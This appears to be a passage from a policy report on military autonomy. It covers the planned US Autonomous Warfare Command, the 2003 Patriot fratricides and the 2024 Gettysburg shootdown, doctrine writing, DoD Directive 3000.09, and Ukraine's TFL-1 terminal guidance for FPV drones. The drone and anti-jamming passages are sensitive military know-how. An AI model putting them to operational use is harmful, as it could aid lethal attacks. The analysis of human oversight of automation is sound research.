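- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics career fields and ratings.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on authority to buy equipment and on service-like authorities.
- **7 January 2027:** send the president a choice for the first permanent commander.
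- **1 October 2027:** begin initial operations.

The first deadline is for the Pentagon's order, and the services will need longer to write job descriptions, open courses and set promotion rules. Hegseth said on 30 September that new specialities were being phased in that day, but the memo is dated later, which illustrates that an announcement comes well before a sailor or soldier can apply.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would let the command start work, but Hegseth can delegate only the powers he has, and a later secretary could take them back. The commander may also arrive late. Even a choice sent on 7 January would leave less than nine months before initial operations, and a four-star appointment needs the Senate's approval.

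Funding is also uncertain. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill that might not pass. Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate approve some budget measures by simple majority. Nearly all the new money sought for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which now works under the portfolio manager, depends on the same kind of bill, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). The group had previously received about $226 million, compared with the $54 billion now requested.

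Each service will also create a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). A component command normally supplies and manages one service's forces within a joint command. The Army moved first, on 1 October, when Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and told the Army's acquisition chief to put one office in charge of buying priority autonomous systems. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the order did not name a leader. The Army has also ordered autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*.

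The table shows how much of this existed in early December 2026.

| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | Exists, under Hegseth's order of 29 June |
| Project Agincourt | Exists as a temporary planning team |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned, with an approved mission but no permanent commander |
| Service-like authorities | Under discussion with Congress |
| Service components | Planned; the Army has ordered a command of its own |
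| Robotics careers | The Navy has had a rating since 2024; a wider order was due on 4 December |
| Start-up money | Dependent on Congress |

In April 2026 General Francis Donovan, who had earlier led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command within U.S. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a regional organisation that supports Southern Command's own missions. It is separate from the planned national command, which has almost the same name.

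### One command or drones in every unit

Hegseth's case for a separate command rests on speed. He wants to join buying with operations so that operators and engineers can change equipment together. Project Agincourt's leaders have promised to move money and buying decisions closer to front-line units and to judge success by how quickly a working solution arrives, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Speed of delivery is a better measure than completed paperwork, but it could still reward the fast delivery of drones that each need a pilot, unless someone also counts the people needed to operate them.

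Inside Government Contracts argues that a permanent command would take long-term responsibility for requirements and doctrine. Replicator had no such command, and Senate committee officials cited that experience when they explained their proposal to create one. They also cited Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and Russia's later equivalent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The committee considered creating a new service or leaving the work to existing organisations before it chose a command. The Cipher Brief compares the plan with Space Command and Cyber Command, which it says Congress authorised when separate efforts by the services caused duplication or dangerous gaps.

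In 2024 Representative Pat Fallon backed a proposal for a separate drone corps within the Army. Gabe Camarillo, then the Army's under secretary, opposed it because the Army was trying to put drones into all its formations and was still learning how to use them. The Biden White House also warned that such a corps would make soldiers too specialised. These objections concerned a branch of one service, so they apply only partly to a joint command.

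CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* argues more generally that officials find it easier to add commands than to reorganise or close existing ones. Autonomous Warfare Command would be added to the portfolio manager, the component commands and the services' own buying offices. A battalion that finds a fault in its search aircraft could then have more places to report it and be no clearer about who will fix it.

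The best arrangement probably differs by vehicle. An infantry company should own its small drones because it needs them immediately and knows the ground it wants to search. Long-range swarms may be scarce enough for a specialist unit to hold them for several commanders. In either case, common software, training standards and performance records benefit from a central owner. The experience of the Apache squadrons supports this split, since helicopter crews and drone operators learned to work together in the same unit but used radio standards that others had developed.

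Hegseth has backed both approaches. In July 2025 he committed the Pentagon to arming combat units with cheap drones, and the new command is supposed to help those units. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to go through a long process. That would leave time to decide how much the command should own and how much it should provide to others.

Careers may be the hardest part to settle. Special Operations Command has its own budget, but by law it only monitors its officers' promotions, which the services still control. If Congress copies that model, a soldier could spend ten years under Autonomous Warfare Command and then face an Army promotion board whose members have never supervised a drone.

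## Training people to supervise automation: the Patriot air defence system

A career in uncrewed systems can keep people for years, but they still have to learn to supervise a machine that rarely goes wrong. The US Army has faced this problem since 1984, when it fielded Patriot, a system of radars, computers and launchers that can shoot down aircraft and missiles with very little human help. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators later found that the Army had taught crews to trust the computer but not to recognise its mistakes.

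### Why monitoring is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators to do whatever could not be automated. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder. People cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. They also lose skills they seldom use, yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

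*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a "Catch-22" in which a force installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then expects a person to notice when its decisions are wrong.

Experiments support much of this argument. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. Their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulator while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. People who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures, so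 overreliance is partly a way of saving attention for other tasks, which a supervisor with several vehicles has a strong reason to do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people would check an automated aid against instruments that were always correct. Students without the aid noticed 97% of important events. Those with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time.

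The evidence on fading skills is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less automation than usual. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Occasional manual flying would therefore not be enough to maintain the skills a supervisor needs most.

### What a Patriot crew decides

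*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has two main operating modes. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

| | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | Tracks and classifies objects and helps the crew to engage them | Does the same, then fires |
| The crew | Must authorise each engagement | Can stop an engagement |
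| If the crew does nothing | No missile leaves the launcher | The system fires |

The crew can abort a missile in flight. Each battery has its own control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An Air Force authority normally gives permission to engage.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does next.

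### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

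The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try a second, simpler IFF mode because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

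The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

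The two shootdowns involved the same four kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a friendly aircraft that did not answer IFF | Radar interference looked like a ballistic missile |
| Communication | The battery had no direct link to its battalion | The director meant "prepare", but the order allowed the system to fire |
| Procedure | Rules allowed self-defence on the computer's classification, and planners ignored Patriot positions when choosing return routes | Units relied on standby to prevent firing but stayed in automatic mode |
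| Training | Drills covered generic threats but not false alarms | The director did not know, or forgot, what "ready" would do |

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and punishing one officer would not have stopped another from giving the same order.

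In the British inquiry's account, the Patriot crew chose to fire on the Tornado. The director in the F/A-18 case did not realise that the order would fire anything. Requiring approval might well have saved the F/A-18, but it would not have saved the Tornado unless the crew also had better information or more reason to doubt the computer.

### Why rare mistakes mattered

In its public summary on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, but only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, which was one for every 20,500 flights but two of the units' 11 engagements (18%). With so few real targets among so many friendly flights, a crew should have been suspicious of every alarm, even from a very accurate system.

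The board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces such problems to how the Pentagon buys software. Operators usually don't test a system until its design is nearly finished and expensive to change. Tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army didn't correct the fault or teach operators about it. The false track that led to the F/A-18's loss was harder to predict.

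### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

Hawley's early studies supported the view that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded the system it told units not to use that mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews working by hand were too slow to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army came out of the war confident in the automatic mode, despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about the risks in a 1992 paper. The Army then gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

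After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent months interviewing staff and watching crews train. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes two main causes. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators the rest, and crews had then relied too much on the automation. The team recommended giving operators real control over engagements and reconsidering how much expertise they needed.

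Much of this history comes from Hawley, who had warned the Army and felt events had proved him right. But others reached similar conclusions. The Army's own board criticised training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control.

### What changed after 2003

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added checks to the chain of people who approve an engagement, taught operators to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. It also added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent to each engagement. This gave crews the control they had sought by keeping the system on standby, without the risk that switching it to ready would make it fire.

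Training was harder to change. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a trial course around deliberate practice, in which expert instructors set difficult problems and give feedback. The trial went well, and units were later able to buy extra training equipment, but the Army largely ignored the new way of teaching, which Hawley thought mattered most. He also says it takes several years to reach even a journeyman's level, and routine transfers moved people on before they became proficient.

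DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Pentagon test office's review for fiscal year 2013, found that training was inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of two earlier software versions. Many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to deploying units just before the test. The Army had also written down its procedures without properly trying them out first, and some made the system perform worse.

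In 2017 Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had become less optimistic about supervisory control itself. He argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate.

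### When missiles leave seconds to decide

Patriot has an automatic mode because waiting for a person to act can also get people killed. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot battery to fail to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

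A large attack would leave even less time. If ten missiles arrive together, and the crew has 60 seconds and needs 15 to check each one, it can approve only four engagements. Hawley accepts that the automatic mode is necessary in such an attack, but warns that operators who trust it too little can do harm by holding it back.

Using automatic mode for ballistic missiles and requiring approval for aircraft would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had classified it as a ballistic missile. When choosing a mode, commanders also need to consider how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how large an attack they expect. With thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, as in 2003, an extra check is usually worth the delay. It may not be if intelligence points to a mass attack and friendly aircraft have cleared the area. Crews need practice in switching between the two modes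 as well as in using each one.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before a unit gets permission to fire. No more missiles came during the war, so the new rule was never tested against one.

### The cruiser *Gettysburg*

The US Navy made similar mistakes 21 years later. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing. The jet's two aviators ejected just before the cruiser's missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

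The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with the ship's IFF and with Link 16, the data network it shared with aircraft. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The people on watch wrongly believed both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of a possible mistake, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

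According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, USS Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that night's strikes. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, but also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team couldn't help him recover. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

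The captain chose to fire, rather than the computer firing before anyone could stop it. The case is more like that of the Tornado. Both crews took a missing IFF identification as a sign of an enemy when the equipment was at fault, on the aircraft in 2003 and on the ship in 2024. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting the type of combat system the ship used, and it has started 15 training initiatives. As with Patriot, the software may be easier to fix than the training.

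Two incidents in 2026 may add to this evidence once investigators finish, although neither appears to involve a system like Patriot. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down American jets. On 4 December, an American pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026).

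### What applies to uncrewed vehicles

The clearest lesson for supervisors of uncrewed vehicles is to train for rare failures. If each search aircraft makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 flying hours, a soldier who supervises four of them for 20 hours a month will see about one mistake a year. A two-year posting would provide about two chances to learn, both during real missions. A simulator can provide many more, but Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that the failures should come at unpredictable intervals. Otherwise soldiers may learn to watch closely only when they expect a failure.

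Supervisors also need to learn that an aircraft that stops reporting may have crashed, lost its radio or met a jammer. A soldier who has practised only one of these may assume it every time. An order such as "ready" must mean the same thing to everyone and in every mode. Confusion about who has control can also cause accidents. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about which station controlled the propellers. *Machine Failing* blames the ship's touch-screen controls, which the Navy had developed without consulting its own human factors experts. A unit that passes drones between control stations could face the same confusion.

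The extreme time pressure applies less widely. A search aircraft can often circle while its supervisor decides what to do, whereas a Patriot crew that waits may let a missile through. The aircraft's supervisor also usually knows which vehicles are friendly, because they are the supervisor's own. A mistaken route is easier to correct than a mistaken launch. However, the supervisor must keep track of several vehicles.

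Armed vehicles that defend something are closer to Patriot. If fast boats attack a harbour, a drone boat that stops to wait for its operator may let the attackers reach the ships it is guarding. Its operators would need Patriot-style practice with false alarms and mass attacks, and a clear rule for when the boat may fire without them.

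## How doctrine for humans and autonomous systems is written

US joint doctrine, which all the services share, has to describe methods that already work. This requirement should prevent a repeat of the Army's untested Patriot procedures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) bases joint doctrine on capabilities the forces already have and on validated lessons from operations, exercises and experiments.

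### From a lesson to a manual

Suppose Army units find that one soldier can supervise four search aircraft in good conditions but only two under jamming. The Army could put this in one of its own manuals. If the Navy and the Marine Corps fly the same aircraft, the lesson may belong in a new joint publication, which would usually go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
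| Proposal | A service or combatant command | Proposes the subject at a planning conference, where members vote on it |
| Assignment | The Joint Staff's doctrine division | Names a lead author, a Joint Staff sponsor and sometimes technical reviewers |
| Drafting | The lead author, usually an office in a service or command | Turns the lesson into general guidance |
| Comment | Every member organisation | Sends one agreed position on the draft |
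| Working group | The author, sponsor and members | Settle disagreements, by vote if necessary |
| Approval | A Joint Staff director | Approves the text, which the director for joint force development then signs |

In November 2025 the Joint Staff introduced a 300-day process for revising an existing publication and a 100-day process for smaller changes. A new publication can take longer to start because the planning conference usually meets only twice a year, so a proposal that just misses one waits about six months. If the work then took the same 300 days as a revision, the manual would appear about 16 months after the units reported their lesson.

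Doctrine on a subject may also wait years for revision. The last public edition of the joint manual on targeting dates from 2018, and the Pentagon approved its replacement in April 2026, according to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post summarising a Bloomberg report.

The 19 voting members are the Joint Staff, the 11 combatant commands, the six armed services (including the Coast Guard) and the National Guard Bureau. Laboratories have no vote, so the people who measured an operator's limits have to persuade their service to defend the figures. The Navy might object that a limit of "two aircraft under jamming" is wrong for its boats. An easy compromise would be to tell commanders to "consider operator workload", but that would not help a battalion plan its shifts.

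Vague wording then affects training. The forces keep a list of approved joint tasks, each citing a joint publication as its main source. Commanders must use it to choose their forces' essential tasks, and it also guides exercises, readiness reports and requirements. An exercise can test whether units keep to a limit for jamming if the manual sets one, but if the manual only mentions workload, the people running the exercise have to invent their own standard.

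### Why concepts come before equipment

A concept helps a force decide what to buy and test, so the force has to publish it before the equipment exists. Doctrine written that early would be risky, because schools would teach it and commanders would plan around it. If the US Army had written a manual for its robotic combat vehicle in 2023, it would have had to withdraw the manual when it cancelled the vehicle in 2025. In 2024 the Army was still experimenting with human-machine integrated formations, its term for units that combine soldiers and robots.

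Britain's best-known text on the subject is a concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), produced in 2018 by the Ministry of Defence's centre for concepts and doctrine. According to the ministry's summary, it covers economic and technological trends, how robots and artificial intelligence might develop in conflict, and how human-machine teams could give Britain a military advantage. It is meant for people who plan future forces, and it does not bind commanders or set crew sizes.

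Later publications have kept concepts and rules separate. Walker and Smeddle's *Decision-making*, which the same centre released in May 2024, examines how people teamed with machines make decisions. It was the fourth of five unedited papers written to prepare for another concept note, on command and control, due late that year. The ministry's binding rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, whose November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight". This separation lets concept writers speculate freely, but soldiers looking for instructions have to know which document contains them.

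The United States also has documents that fall between a concept and doctrine. A joint doctrine note fills a temporary gap but is "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". Since November 2025, joint manuals can include a "futures chapter" on emerging practices and possible challenges. More readers see new ideas this way, but some may assume their unit can already do everything an approved manual describes.

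The US Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1, last published in April 2025, gives guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) across the service's main missions, according to its *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*. CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025) reports that the note draws on joint policy, law, academic research and expert advice, and that it identifies gaps in existing guidance. A note suits a subject with known gaps because it lets the Air Force give commanders some help without claiming to have settled the matter.

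### How the texts describe the person's job

Australia has a policy but, so far, no detailed standard for commanders. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI system. The commander doesn't know the people who prepared the target and has to ask the legal officer whether Australian or allied standards apply. The author argues that the answer isn't in Australia's published doctrine, although the commander is still responsible under Australian law. The table includes the policies the author compares.

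| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding policy | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Binding policy | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Principles that members have agreed | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility |
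| Australian AI policy (2026) | Binding policy | Lawful use, agreed values and proportionate controls |
| US Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 (2025) | Guidance | Use of AI across the service's missions |
| UK Joint Concept Note 1/18 (2018) | Concept | Military advantage through human-machine teams |

Three of the four policies rely on the word "appropriate", and a planner could not determine from any of the phrases in the table how many vehicles to assign to one person. General wording is useful in a national policy because fan-out varies with conditions, so a fixed ratio would soon be wrong. But a force can state the conditions along with the number, as in "no more than two aircraft per operator when jamming is likely". That sentence would suit a unit's procedures or an Army manual better than a policy for a whole ministry.

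Procedures for Army drones are closer to an operator's daily work. Before a flight, crews normally plan what the aircraft will do if its radio link fails, such as climb and fly to an agreed point, and they tell airspace controllers the plan. This works well for one aircraft, but a supervisor who loses the link to four at once also needs to know which one to recover first and how to keep them apart at the agreed point.

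NATO has no equivalent of the American directive. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025), published by two of NATO's specialist centres, examines how teams of humans and machines could help headquarters command operations. Like the British concept note, the study may influence later doctrine, but members do not have to follow it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Joint doctrine must be consistent with Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. An officer might therefore send an armed drone boat to guard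 a harbour for one night, limit it to attacking fast boats in a marked area, and meet this part of the policy without approving each shot.

As preconditions, other parts of the Department of Defense's directive require that the weapon pass realistic tests and keep to the time and area the commander intended. Trained operators must also be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch functions on and off. The 2012 version added that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets by itself when it loses radio contact.

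These rules reflect some of the human factors findings. Clear controls and status displays address the kind of confusion that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003. But the directive does not limit the number of vehicles per operator, the operator's workload or the length of a watch, so a system with excellent controls could still leave one tired operator with more vehicles than they can follow.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest version of the directive for still letting the Pentagon waive the senior officials' review, the directive's strictest safeguard, when the military need is urgent. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. The services may have avoided building weapons that needed the review, or the exemptions may have covered everything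 they wanted to build.

### The directive and targeting doctrine in 2026

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original US Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 version the first major update since 2012 (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version by 3 September, as well as annual reviews. The published text still appears to be the one from January 2023.

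The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. These aims may conflict. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revised weapons policy shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

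The update could also widen the directive's scope. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because officials still tend to apply it to the drone or missile itself. Under the wider definition, a swarm "orchestrator" could need the same review as an armed drone if it selected targets and ordered attacks without further approval.

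According to a summary of a news report on SoftwareSeni, a company blog, the new targeting manual moves people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts, with a veto they may have only seconds to use. The Pentagon has not released the text, and the summary is weak evidence for its exact wording. If the summary is right, the change resembles the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 6, the machine acts unless somebody objects.

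A manual alone cannot make that change lawful. Under the directive, a system that works this way is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and needs the senior review unless exempt. Skitka and colleagues found that people often accept an automated aid's wrong advice, so the veto might also be of little use in practice.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Many of these texts describe people and machines as a team. Supporters of the word "team" think it makes designers ask what one member needs from another. Participants in a research workshop for the U.S. Department of Defense proposed that each teammate, human or machine, form a picture of itself, its partner and the team, and use it to communicate and act with its partner.

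*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea of the machine as a teammate into design requirements, such as that a person should be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. A designer who thinks of a search aircraft as a teammate rather than a tool might give it a battery gauge but also make it warn the supervisor ten minutes before it has to leave a valley uncovered. A supervisor with four aircraft would find that warning far more useful than a fourth gauge to watch.

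Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues against calling machines "teammates" in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He holds that people are responsible for what computers do, and that designers should build powerful tools that people control instead of imitating a human colleague. This objection matters most in doctrine. "The team will identify the target" leaves unclear who has to check it, and writing "the sergeant will confirm the target" settles that. An inquiry cannot hold an aircraft responsible, so it has to question people such as the sergeant, the commander and the software's designers.

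How a machine is presented may also change whom people blame. In the 2024 experiment, the 32 volunteers trusted low-ranking, human-like agents more and blamed them less. The sample was small and the task was simulated, so the result is only a reason to be careful with the word.

"Teaming" is also too broad to work as an instruction. A speaker at the Royal Australian Air Force's presentation *Human Machine Teaming Challenges, Opportunities and Gaps* noted that it can mean anything from ordinary computer use to crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones, and asked for clear definitions. An Apache gunner and a clerk using a chatbot could both be in "human-machine teams", but they need different rules.

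The two sides are closer on design than they appear. An engineer can require an early battery warning without calling the aircraft a teammate, and Directive 3000.09 calls for understandable controls and status displays without using the word. It therefore seems reasonable to use "teammate" only in research and early design, where it can lead to good ideas, and to name the responsible person in every order and manual.

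### When software changes every month

If a company updates its software monthly, about ten versions will come out during a 300-day revision and three during a 100-day change. Much of a manual can remain valid through these updates. A rule that one named soldier is responsible for each aircraft will still be good guidance, but an instruction to check each aircraft every two minutes may not be. Forces therefore usually put lasting principles in doctrine and details in procedures, which units can change faster.

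Somebody still has to notice when an update makes a procedure wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that even an improvement can lead users into mistakes. An article on The Cove suggests that lawyers should consider reviewing AI tools again when their underlying model changes, not only when a force buys them. Units could review crew numbers in the same way. After a major update to the search aircraft's autopilot, a unit would have to measure again how long a soldier can leave each aircraft alone, and it would keep the old ratio of soldiers to aircraft until it had the result.

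The author also wants units to write and test their own procedures while they wait for doctrine. The proposals include reading out the AI system's confidence and the source of its data before a strike, flagging recommendations from a recently updated model, and requiring a second person to approve riskier strikes. Reviews after each strike would inform later doctrine.

Units could try these ideas at their next exercise, but the procedures have to fit the time available. One proposal is a script of five questions for the legal officer. In the proposal's example, the officer has 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and answer. A second approver could catch more mistakes but adds someone to the crew, which reduces any saving from automation. Units that invent procedures separately may also give the same order different meanings.

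CSIS recommends putting new software into training and exercises from the start, so that doctrine develops alongside it rather than years later. The Pentagon's planned Swarm Forge packages similarly include tactics as well as drones. But early users learn how an unfinished system behaves, so their instructors need to record which lessons depend on a particular version.

Officials can issue rules quickly when they want to. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer signed guidance on AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect eight days later. Those eight days do not include the drafting, and the guidance covers developing software, not using it in combat. The software may therefore start changing faster before anyone speeds up the writing of doctrine manuals.

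Staffing may slow the work as much as the formal steps do. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported on an audit of the Pentagon's plan for responsible use of AI. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explained that staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

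## Ukraine: changing equipment and practice during the war

Changes to Ukrainian drones often begin with a problem in a front-line unit, and large purchases, courses and written guidance come later. A guidance device called TFL-1 went from its first reported use in a brigade to mass production in about six months. It helps small attack drones hit their targets after jamming cuts the radio link, but each drone still needs a pilot and several other people.

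### The problem at the front

TFL-1 is for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, usually into the target. Operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that the success rate for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones was only 10% to 15%. Even highly skilled pilots typically reached only 30% to 50%.

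Many drone attacks fail in the last few seconds. Russian units surround valuable equipment with jammers that each cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Ukraine's own jammers add to the problem, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who then commanded the country's drone forces.

Some units avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a long fibre-optic cable. According to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Yaroslav Azhniuk said that a shortage of cable was pushing units towards devices like TFL-1, though he has an interest in the comparison because his company, The Fourth Law, makes TFL-1.

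### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance takes over the last part of an attack. One such system, TFL-1, consists of a camera and a small computer that fit where the drone's front camera normally goes. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, then one algorithm tracks it while another flies the drone, so the attack continues even if the radio link fails.

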